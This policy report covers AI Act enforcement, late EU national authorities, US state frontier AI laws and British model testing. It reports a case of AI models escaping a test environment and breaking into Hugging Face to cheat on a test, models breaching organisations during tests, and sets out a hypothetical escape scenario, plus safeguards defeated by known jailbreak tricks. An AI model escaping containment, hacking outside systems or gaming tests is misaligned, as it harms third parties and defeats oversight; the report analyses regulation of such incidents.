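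The Board's weakness does less harm when two national authorities disagree. If one restricts the start-up's tool and another objects, a separate procedure lets the Commission decide whether the restriction is justified. If one authority does nothing, the others can still act in their own markets. But only the AI Office supervises the developer's own assistant, and the only backstop above it is the courts.

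The law also limits how information is shared within the Commission. ChatGPT falls under both the DSA and the AI Act, and the Commission enforces both. According to the introduction to the amending law, the review of an AI system in a very large search engine should begin with the risk assessments and audits required by the DSA. Yet officials may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other "only provided the undertaking agrees". The binding text of Article 75a repeats this condition for information collected by the AI Office.

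This protects companies from handing over a document for one purpose and then seeing it used in an unrelated case. But a company under investigation has little reason to agree, so the AI Office may have to request a document that colleagues in the same institution already have. The office can demand the document under its own powers, so it would lose time more than evidence, but it first has to know that the document exists.

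The Act seems to cover a frontier model that its developer uses only inside the company, although the text on this point is confusing. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Some purely internal uses are exempt, but not if the model has systemic risk.

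But the same passage of the Act's introduction excludes models used before release "for the sole purpose of research, development and prototyping activities" (quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7*, 2024). A developer that uses an unreleased model to write code and design experiments for the next one could call this work research. The duties also apply only if the developer offers the model in the EU or a system based on it is put into service there, as artificialintelligenceact.eu explains, so they would not cover a model used only in a Californian office.

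Developers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so the AI Office may hear about a model before its release. But if the developer never offers the model in the EU, the office would probably struggle to enforce anything. An unreleased model can still cause harm in Europe, for example if someone steals it or the developer loses control of it.

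### Whether to centralise further

The best argument for having the AI Office supervise more AI systems is that it already supervises the models they depend on. A fault in one model can appear in dozens of products in different countries, and each national authority may see only one of them. The AI Office could compare the cases and investigate the model directly, without going through the 30-day procedure for sharing information. The introduction to the amending law gives similar reasons for the current transfer, citing coherence and the reach of these systems.

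Split supervision could also affect competition. If the developer sold its own screening tool, the AI Office would supervise it, while national authorities would still supervise the start-up's rival tool. One company might face a stricter supervisor, although both sell the same product built on the same model. The start-up might also have to deal with several authorities across the EU, while the developer would deal with only one.

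The amending law leaves some systems with national authorities mainly because those authorities have specialist knowledge. A medical device authority knows how doctors use devices and what happens when one fails, and a financial supervisor already has files on the banks it supervises. National authorities are also better placed to deal with thousands of employers, hospitals and local councils in their own languages. Several countries have been late to appoint their authorities, which weakens this argument for now, but an authority that starts late can still do its job well.

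The AI Office may also lack the staff for a larger role. Under the amended Act, it is to receive adequate resources, but the amount is not specified and depends on the normal budget procedure. The Office can recover the full cost of its work from a company only if it finds that the company broke the rules. An annual fee like the one under the DSA would be more reliable, because the Office would have the money before an investigation began.

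Moving more cases to Brussels would also increase the damage done when the AI Office makes a mistake or gives in to the kind of trade pressure the Commission has faced over the DSA. No national authority could step in if a trade dispute delayed a case.

For these reasons, supervision of the start-up, the bank and the device manufacturer should probably stay national. It would be more useful to let a national authority impose temporary measures in its own country when the AI Office refuses its request or misses the four-month deadline. The AI Office would still make the final decision, but it could no longer block action by failing to act on a case.

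## The AI Act in practice: late national authorities and the first actions against developers

Every EU government had to name a market surveillance authority for AI by 2 August 2025. In November 2026, 16 of the 27 had still not finished doing so, which meant that in some countries nobody could enforce parts of the AI Act. The AI Office acted more quickly. It gained its enforcement powers over model developers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal questions before the end of that month.

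### Sixteen late countries

A week before the deadline, *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that 13 governments had announced no authority and 21 had not submitted a law to put the Act into effect. ECO News' *Portugal is not alone* (2025) counted seven countries on the European Commission's official list that September. By March 2026 the list in the Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* had only eight: Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain. Three of the eight choices still needed final adoption.

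The Commission's list made the situation look somewhat worse than it was. Denmark's law took effect on the day of the deadline, yet it was still missing from the list the following spring. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) attributes such omissions to the time it takes to notify the Commission and update its databases. In June 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks national laws on AI, counted nine countries that had named all the authorities they needed. Another 12 had partly done so, and six had named none.

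The November figure comes from a Politico report, which the Greek news site ot.gr relayed just before EU leaders held their first joint meeting on AI, in Dublin. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had not chosen an authority. The Commission confirmed that ten other governments had made provisional choices that still needed formal approval. Hungary's inclusion is odd because the Future of Life Institute had recorded a 2025 decree giving the job to the country's enterprise minister. The number of late countries may therefore be off by one or two.

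A provisional authority is better than none, since companies at least know whom to ask. But an authority without a legal mandate would struggle to defend a fine in court. By June, for example, Germany's cabinet had approved a draft law giving the role to the Federal Network Agency, but both chambers of parliament still had to pass it.

### Why governments were late

*Who Oversees AI in the EU?* identifies three main causes of the delays. Some governments could not agree on how to divide the work among existing regulators, which reportedly held up France for months. Others, such as Luxembourg, had a bill ready but were waiting for parliament. In Germany, an early election slowed the process.

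Dividing the work is a common problem. Cabas Arráiz found that about two-thirds of the 30 European countries he examined had chosen to share it among several regulators. Sharing the work does not have to be slow, however. Ireland gave the job to 15 existing bodies and was still among the first six countries to appoint its authorities, according to Mondaq's *Ireland Adopts Distributed Model For AI Oversight*.

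Governments also had reason to think they would face few consequences for waiting. In June 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, would not rule out postponing parts of the Act. Biometric Update's *Digital rights groups urge EU to implement AI Act according to schedule* reports that 31 campaign groups said the Commission's lack of response had encouraged governments to hesitate.

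### What is not enforced in the meantime

The EU has postponed the rules that depend most on national authorities, those for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the amending law gives two reasons, late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Governments that missed the deadline for setting up their authorities therefore contributed to the postponement, which in turn made their delay less serious.

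| Rules | Start date | Does a missing national authority matter now? |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Yes |
| Duties on model developers | 2 August 2025, enforceable from 2 August 2026 | No, the AI Office enforces them |
| Telling people about chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
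| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 | Not yet |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Not yet |

The postponement will have effects after 2027 because a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start will fall under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements. Systems meant for public authorities face a stricter rule.

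Since February 2025 the AI Act has barred employers from using AI to read their workers' emotions, with a few exceptions. If an Austrian employer bought such software from a small supplier in November 2026, its workers had no Austrian market surveillance authority to complain to. The AI Office was not responsible either, because the supplier had not trained the underlying model. Authorities in other countries could act against the supplier in their own markets, but not against the Austrian employer. The workers could still try the courts or the data protection regulator.

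The 31 groups' main example was Hungary, which had passed a law allowing facial recognition to monitor Pride events. Legal experts considered this use a banned practice under the Act. The government that wanted to use the technology also had to appoint an authority to supervise it. Its decree gave that role to a minister, although the Act requires national authorities to be independent and impartial.

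When a country has no authority to enforce the AI Act, the Commission can sometimes use another law instead. On the day the ban on sexual images made without consent took effect, the Commission used the Digital Services Act to question Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about apps that undress people in photographs, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). If an app store removes such an app, users everywhere lose access, including in countries with no authority to pursue its maker. However, the Commission's guidelines on the ban were still a draft, open for comment until January 2027.

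### No infringement procedures yet

The Commission has warned since at least the spring of 2026 that it may open infringement procedures against countries without an authority, but it does not appear to have opened any by early December. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, asked it to open them in a letter that Politico obtained. The campaign groups had called for "immediate and decisive action" more than a year earlier, in the letter that epicenter.works published.

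The Commission does bring cases under other laws against countries that fail to appoint authorities. It sent formal notices to 18 countries that had not appointed a coordinator for the EU's law on data sharing, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission reminds 18 Member States*. In November 2026 it opened cases against Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland over missing authorities under the law against deforestation, as EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026) reports. Bulgaria's case concerned rubber, the only product for which it had not appointed an authority. Bulgaria had also appointed no AI authority, but none of the three actions against it that month, listed in *ЕК с три процедури срещу България през ноември*, concerned the AI Act.

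The deforestation cases came almost three years after the deadline, so the Commission may just be slow. It would also have been awkward to sue governments for failing to prepare for rules that the Commission wanted to postpone. The Commission lost that excuse in July 2026, when the amended Act became law. A first judgment would not bring a fine, just as it would not for the countries that had no working coordinator for online platforms. But a formal notice would take the Commission little effort and would give governments a deadline to respond.

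### Estonia's proposal for a single supervisor

In November 2026 Estonia's minister for justice and digital affairs, Liisa Pakosta, responded to criticism from the Commission by arguing that central oversight of AI at EU level would be the best solution. ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework* reports that she expects Estonia to make the necessary decisions early in the next parliament's term, and that Estonia and the Finnish prime minister have been leading efforts on the issue.

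Central oversight would have advantages for a country of about 1.4 million people. Specialists who can examine an AI system are scarce and expensive, and the same hiring tool may be on sale in all 27 countries. One team could examine the tool once, and companies would deal with one interpretation of the law. A single supervisor would also close the gaps left by governments that never appoint anyone.

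Pakosta blamed part of the delay on the EU's decision to change the law along the way. This explains some of the hesitation in 2026, but not the missed August 2025 deadline, because the Commission had not yet proposed the changes by then. Cyprus and Malta are smaller than Estonia and had both appointed authorities by June 2026, so Estonia is not too small to comply. Cyprus gave every role to its existing communications regulator.

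The main argument against the proposed central supervisor is that much of the work requires knowledge of a particular industry or workplace. Ireland's 15 bodies include its central bank, its medicines regulator and its workplace relations commission, and the Irish government hoped companies would find it easier to comply under regulators they already knew. A new central supervisor would have to build that knowledge or ask the same national bodies for help. The EU would also need to amend the Act again, and the change would probably come too late for the high-risk rules that start in December 2027.

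A voluntary transfer, like the one EU aviation law allows for airlines, would be more practical. Adding this option to the AI Act would help Estonia without forcing Ireland to dismantle the system it has already set up. However, the AI Office could not accept many transfers with its present staff, and governments that neglect their duties might not request one.

### The Hugging Face breach

In the second half of July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that an agent running on the models reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, then broke into Hugging Face to cheat on the test it was taking. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed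 that three of its Claude models had breached real organisations during cybersecurity tests. A configuration error had left the test environments connected to the internet, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*.

The AI Office was the responsible authority in the EU. It could ask OpenAI questions, but it could not yet compel the company to answer or do anything else. The Act's duties on model developers, including the duty to report serious incidents, had applied for almost a year. The Commission's powers to investigate, order corrections and impose fines began only on 2 August, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. National market surveillance authorities had no power over models.

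The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that Europe's response to the breach "has been silence". Another complaint was that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post. The EU may still have been in private contact with developers, and a Commission official told Soares that the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with them. But if the EU did first learn of the breach from the blog post, either OpenAI failed to report it or the law did not require a report.

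The law may well not have required one. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that The New York Times described the breach as a murky area for enforcement because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. The exemption is easier to apply to an unreleased model than to one already on sale. Stan identifies one of the two models as OpenAI's flagship, and if OpenAI was already selling that model in the EU, its duties should have continued during internal tests.

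The start of the Commission's powers solved the timing problem but left the testing exemption in place. The exemption makes sense while a test stays inside the developer's own systems, because developers need to be able to look for dangerous behaviour before release without fearing a fine. That reasoning no longer applies once a test damages somebody else. The EU could keep the exemption and still require developers to report any test in which a model gains access to an outside system without permission.

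### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests to model developers in August 2026, probably on 24 August. That date comes from Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers and who had watched the AI Office's approach at first hand. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, which is less likely because it was a Saturday.

Mondaq describes two sets of requests. In the first, on safety and security, the Commission asked developers how they protect their models, whether outside experts evaluate them and how they monitor them after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The second set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission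 asked them for those summaries and for an explanation of how they comply with copyright law.

The choice of recipients for the second set was sensible, because a missing summary is easy to prove and the companies had already passed up the chance to talk. The safety requests are harder to follow up, because a company can describe its precautions at length without showing that they work. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* notes that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

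The letters were titled "Simple request for information". In cases about AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request but can be fined for a misleading answer. According to Mondaq, the rules for models are stricter, and a developer can be fined for ignoring a request.

By late November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission does not appear to have fined any model developer or ordered one to change a model. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, complained in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted.

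It is too early to blame the AI Office for the lack of fines. The quickest of the Commission's first three fines under the Digital Services Act came 19 months after it opened the case, and the AI Office had held its powers for only four months. But there are reasons to watch for excessive caution. In July, after the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under its competition rules for large digital platforms, US President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. The New York Times reported in September that the Commission's leaders had not decided whether to regulate AI more firmly, given the possible economic and political repercussions.

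Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. An early decision on a missing training summary would be a modest start, but it would show developers that the Commission enforces its requests.

### Whether the AI Office has enough staff

Reported sizes of the AI Office differ mainly because they cover different teams. A Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff in six teams, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team. The widely reported figure of 36 refers to the unit that evaluates models, and seems to be a slightly different count of the safety team. Some later reports gave 36 as the EU's entire enforcement staff for AI, leaving out the compliance team and the national authorities.

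Even the larger figures are small for the task. Malta's financial regulator, by comparison, has 550 staff. The second set of requests alone went to more than 30 companies, so the compliance team has about one official for each. Soares names eight large companies in her account of the EU's voluntary code of practice for model developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and X. If the safety team worked only on these companies, it would have fewer than five people for each. They would have to read the company's safety documents, test its models and investigate incidents, while the company could assign far more people to its replies.

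The AI Office's job also grew in August 2026, when it began supervising some AI systems as well as models, and again in December with the ban on sexual images made without consent. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which would increase the total staff by about a quarter, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reports that eight think tanks asked for 160 enforcement staff by 2030, more than four times the 36 they counted.

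Touzet advises concentrating the existing staff on the few developers with the most capable models, which seems right while the AI Office is this small. But less prominent developers would then face little scrutiny unless someone complained. The AI Office has opened channels for complaints, including an anonymous one for employees and contractors. The anonymous channel should be especially useful for reporting incidents during internal tests, which outsiders may never notice.

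More posts will help only if the AI Office can fill them with people who know how to test advanced models, and the developers it oversees are competing to hire the same people. The Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, and it can call on its panel of outside experts. But it will still depend heavily on what developers tell it for the next few years, so it should check at least some of their answers to its August requests by testing the models itself.

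## Frontier developers under American and British rules with no common supervisor

Most of the developers that the AI Office supervises train and test their models in the United States, where the main rules come from three states. Congress could override those rules, but it had passed no comprehensive AI law by December 2026. The United Kingdom has no law on frontier AI and relies on agreements with the companies.

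### Three state laws from one template

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027 and copy much of its wording. All three define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model has some duties, but the heavier ones apply only to large frontier developers, whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

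The laws mostly require disclosure, and a developer does not need a state's approval to release a model. A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risk, protects unreleased models from theft and responds to incidents. When it releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. About every three months, it must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. The states can therefore learn something about a model before its release, when the EU AI Act may not yet apply.

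"Catastrophic risk" covers only cases in which a model foreseeably contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

The table compares SB 53 with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and with New York's rules, which are in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) and related sections.

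| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
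| Protection for employees who report dangers | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, which are tiny for the companies concerned. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.005% of that revenue, whereas the AI Act allows fines of up to 3%. New York bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without registering, but under the New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) the penalty is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid fees.

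The most useful provision may be the penalty for a large developer that breaks its own framework. If a company promises to isolate its tests from the internet and fails to, the attorney general can sue without proving harm. But the company writes the framework, so a cautious lawyer will keep its promises vague. Illinois's auditors should help, because they will see the unredacted documents and assess the company's internal controls.

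New York is building the largest supervisor of the three, although it is starting late. According to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, DIGIT made its first full-time hire in September 2026 and planned to add more staff within months. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review the companies' frameworks. Large developers pay for DIGIT through an annual charge, as the largest online platforms pay for their supervision in the EU. The attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

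The states have no system of mutual recognition, so New York can penalise a Californian developer whose model operates in New York without waiting for California, where most of the companies are based. This avoids the problem that host authorities had with diesel cars and crypto licences. The burden on developers is modest so far because the state laws are so similar, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an emerging common state model. The final version of New York's law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, moved closer to California's definitions but kept its own 72-hour deadline, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

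### Washington as a possible backstop

The US government already tests frontier models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* describes CAISI's agreements as voluntary and its tests as unclassified evaluations of national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. The agreements let CAISI examine a model but not require the developer to change it or delay its release.

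In May 2026 the Trump administration considered requiring government clearance before the release of some AI models. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, compared the idea to the approval of new medicines. The discussions followed Anthropic's preview of its Mythos model, which raised fears about how quickly attackers could exploit software flaws. Congress has not enacted a clearance requirement.

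Most federal activity has instead aimed to restrain the states. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz tried to attach a restriction on state AI laws to a budget bill, using federal broadband money to secure compliance. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Republican leaders then considered adding a ban on such laws to the annual defence bill but gave up in December, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025).

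On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. States with "onerous" laws could also lose some of their broadband funding. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports opposition from both parties, including from Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, who said an executive order "can't block states". The executive can challenge state laws in court, but only Congress can override (pre-empt) them by federal law, as Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard* (2026) explains.

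The order reverses the usual role of a backstop, because the task force steps in when a state regulates too much. No one in the federal government is responsible for acting when a state fails to oversee a dangerous developer.

Several more attempts to override state AI laws followed in 2026. In March the White House published a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and its allies in the House considered adding pre-emption to a package of bills on children's online safety (PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*). In July the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection regulator, sought comments on a statement that some state laws were already invalid where they conflicted with federal rules. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's broader AI law, but Colorado replaced it with a weaker one before any court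 ruled.

In a June draft, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a federal regime in exchange for a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build models. The draft included independent audits every six months, penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, and $300 million for CAISI over three years. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) notes that the audit and disclosure duties would expire after three years, along with the freeze, unless Congress renewed them. Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

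### A federal minimum or a federal vacuum

The effect of a federal law depends on whether it overrides stricter state rules, weaker ones, or both. Suppose Congress required developers nationwide to report incidents within seven days. If the law set only a minimum standard, California's 15-day deadline would shorten to seven days, New York's 72-hour deadline would stay, and states with no AI law would gain a seven-day deadline. If the federal rule were also a maximum, New York's deadline would lengthen to seven days. If Congress removed the states' powers without setting a rule of its own, developers would have no deadline in any state.

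The 2025 attempts came close to this last version. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a centre-right think tank, told Roll Call that the main objection was "you can't preempt something with nothing". The June draft addressed that objection because developers would have faced more frequent audits than in Illinois and far higher penalties than in any state.

A federal minimum enforced by a federal regulator would be a backstop. If California's attorney general declined to act against a local company, the federal regulator could, and New York could still require more than the federal minimum. Comparing the laws would be difficult in practice, because a federal act with strong audits and a slow reporting deadline would be stricter than New York's law on one point and weaker on another. Congress would therefore need to tell courts to compare the laws duty by duty.

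Industry has a reasonable argument for one national rule. Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade association, said at a debate on 1 December that conflicting state requirements burden smaller firms most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His argument is more convincing for rules on chatbots or age checks than for the three frontier laws, whose heavier duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to the three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

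Democrats will take over both chambers of Congress after winning November's elections, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). On 19 November Trahan published a new outline for a bill that would keep more protective state laws and override weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). President Trump could veto such a bill. As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides the three state laws.

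### Britain tests models by agreement

The British government set up the AI Security Institute in 2023, originally as the AI Safety Institute. It is part of the government's science and technology department. Its researchers test frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping to make weapons, and look for ways around the developers' safeguards. They often get access before release, which few regulators have. But the developer decides whether to give access and on what terms, and the institute cannot fine a company or stop a release.

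The British government promised legislation on the most powerful AI models in 2024 and repeated the promise into 2025. AI Central's *Passing The Buck* reports that the King's Speech of May 2026, which sets out the government's legislative plans, contained 37 bills, none of them on AI. Ministers had decided that existing regulators should deal with AI where people use it, and in January they asked 19 of them to publish plans. A bill from Lord Holmes would create an AI authority to coordinate the regulators, but it reached the Commons without government support. The government has since given priority to a proposed international compact.

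Regulating use works for a bank's credit-scoring system because a financial regulator already supervises the bank. It works badly for an accident inside a developer's laboratory, where there is no user and none of the 19 regulators is clearly responsible. Voluntary testing partly fills this gap while relations are good. But a company can limit access if it expects an embarrassing result, and it has the strongest reason to do so when the test is most important.

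### One escape, six authorities

Suppose a Californian developer with revenue of $20 billion is testing a model that it already sells worldwide, including in New York, Illinois and the EU. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, its engineers discover that the model has escaped the test environment and broken into other companies' servers in New York, Ireland and Britain, much as OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The model has destroyed data worth $40 million, but nobody is hurt.

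None of the three state laws would clearly require a report. They cover loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. They also cover harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, but $40 million in harm is far below the $1 billion threshold in the definition. Finally, they cover a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, provided the test was not designed to provoke this and the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A model that only exploited a software flaw may not have deceived anyone.

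The EU would require a report, because the AI Act obliges developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice for general-purpose models sets fixed deadlines for these reports. Developers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, after learning that their model was involved. The developer would therefore have to notify the AI Office by Saturday 6 March if it has signed the code. Otherwise, it would have only the vaguer duty in the Act.

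Now suppose the model also disabled the computers of a British hospital, and a delay in treatment injured a patient. This probably counts as loss of control causing bodily injury, and the state laws do not explicitly require the injury to happen in the United States. If the engineers already had good reason to believe there had been an injury, the developer would have to tell New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March. It would have to tell California by 16 March. No AI law would require it to tell the British government.

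The table shows what each authority could expect and do.

| Authority | Deadline for the developer | Definition that decides | Who can demand evidence | Who can order a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | "Critical safety incident" | Attorney general, through general powers or a lawsuit | Nobody under SB 53 |
| New York's DIGIT | 72 hours | Same as California | DIGIT, if it adopts rules on post-incident information; attorney general | Nobody under the RAISE Act |
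| Illinois's emergency agency and attorney general | 72 hours | Same as California | Both can see redacted audit reports from 2028; attorney general | Nobody under SB 315 |
| US federal testing centre (CAISI) | None | None | Only by agreement with the developer | Nobody at CAISI |
| EU AI Office | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | "Serious incident" | AI Office, including access to the model | Commission, for the EU market |
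| UK AI Security Institute | None | None | Only by agreement with the developer | Nobody at the institute |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states also require the developer to tell an "appropriate" authority, such as a police force with jurisdiction, within 24 hours. That authority might be the British police if other patients were still in danger, although the laws do not mention foreign authorities.

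The companies whose servers were damaged may also have to report any breach of personal data to their national regulator, generally within 72 hours under Irish and British data protection law. But they may not know that an AI model was responsible, and only the developer has the records of the test.

These AI laws give no authority the power to order the developer to stop its experiments in California. The Commission could restrict or withdraw the model in the EU, which would put heavy commercial pressure on the company. An American state would have to rely on other laws and persuade a court. Hochul is studying whether to require emergency shutdown mechanisms, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). Such a requirement would also need a rule about who may decide to use them.

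### Gaps that come from definitions

In the version without injuries, the definitions alone explain why regulators in Brussels would receive a report and those in New York would not. The high threshold spares state offices with few staff from reports about every software fault. But an escape that destroys $40 million of data is a good warning of one that could destroy far more, and early warning is the main reason to have incident reports. The states could fix this by also requiring a report whenever a model gains access to an outside system without permission, whatever the damage.

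Another weak point is that none of the three laws defines "loss of control". A developer that shut its model down within an hour could argue that it never lost control. The deadlines also start at different moments. In New York and Illinois, they can start once the developer knows facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has happened. In California, they start when the developer discovers the incident, which gives a slow internal investigation more time.

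Reporting also depends on whether the model was released. If the company had never offered it to anyone, the AI Act's exemption for testing might apply, and the EU might not be told. The RAISE Act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York, so the developer could dispute whether breaking into a New York server counts as operating there. SB 53 has no such limit and would cover the unreleased model, but California's office has the longest deadline.

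### Limits on passing reports to other authorities

An authority that receives a report may be unable to share it. SB 53 lets California send incident reports to its own legislature and governor, to the federal government and to "appropriate state agencies". Illinois has nearly the same list. Neither list mentions other states or foreign governments, and a cautious official would take this as a reason not to forward a report to New York or Dublin.

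New York's law permits more sharing. DIGIT may send incident reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, which seems broad enough to include California, the AI Office and the British institute. It may also share the quarterly summaries about internal use. California's list of what it may share omits these summaries, and its Office of Emergency Services must limit access to staff with a specific need to know.

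The AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if it has a confidentiality arrangement with them that offers adequate protection. The British institute gets much of its information from developers under agreements that affect what it can pass on.

Companies have legitimate reasons to want secrecy, because a report on an escape may describe an unpatched flaw or a method that others could copy. All three states exempt the reports from public disclosure for this reason. Sharing a report with another regulator under the same protection is much less risky than publishing it. California and Illinois could allow such sharing by adding authorities in other states and countries to their lists.

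### No duty to cooperate

Even where the law permits officials to share reports, it does not require them to. Under the state laws, an office "may" transmit a report. In California and Illinois, officials must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security, but neither law requires them to consider the risk to people elsewhere who have not been warned. By contrast, the AI Act requires national authorities and the AI Office to help each other, with a 30-day limit for some requests.

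A future federal reporting rule could improve or weaken oversight. Once a state designates an equivalent federal rule, a developer can meet the state's reporting duties by following that rule. Developers would still have to send New York a copy of each report at the same time as they send it to Washington. California's SB 53 has no such requirement, so the state could stop receiving reports about its own companies. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois would also expect the federal rules to include equivalent audits.

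No one decides which authority should lead. After the escape, New York's attorney general, the AI Office and the Irish data protection regulator could each question the same engineers, while the British institute waited for the company to contact it. Only the developer would know about all the damage. It could truthfully tell each authority about the damage in its own territory without any of them learning that the same model had caused damage in three countries. The simplest remedy would be to require the developer to send the same report to every authority in a place where damage occurred, so that no authority had to decide whether it could share the information.

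### What the national institutes do together

Governments are most closely linked through their testing institutes. The American and British institutes agreed in April 2024 to work together, and later that year they jointly tested two models before release. When the American institute tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it found that publicly known tricks defeated the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. Anthropic released the model in October, and the institutes published their results in November.

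Their December tests of OpenAI's o1, a model now long out of date, showed why a second tester is useful. On the American institute's 40 hacking challenges, o1 solved 45%, compared with 35% for the best earlier model. On the British institute's set, it solved 36% at one level of difficulty, while the best earlier model solved 46%. A government that had seen only one set of results could have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether hacking ability had clearly improved.

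A wider network of institutes, including those of Singapore, Japan, Canada and the EU, has run joint exercises since November 2024. In one, they tested two openly available models in ten languages. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and people had to check the automated scoring. A later exercise, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking. The testers found that settings such as the number of attempts allowed could change the results considerably.

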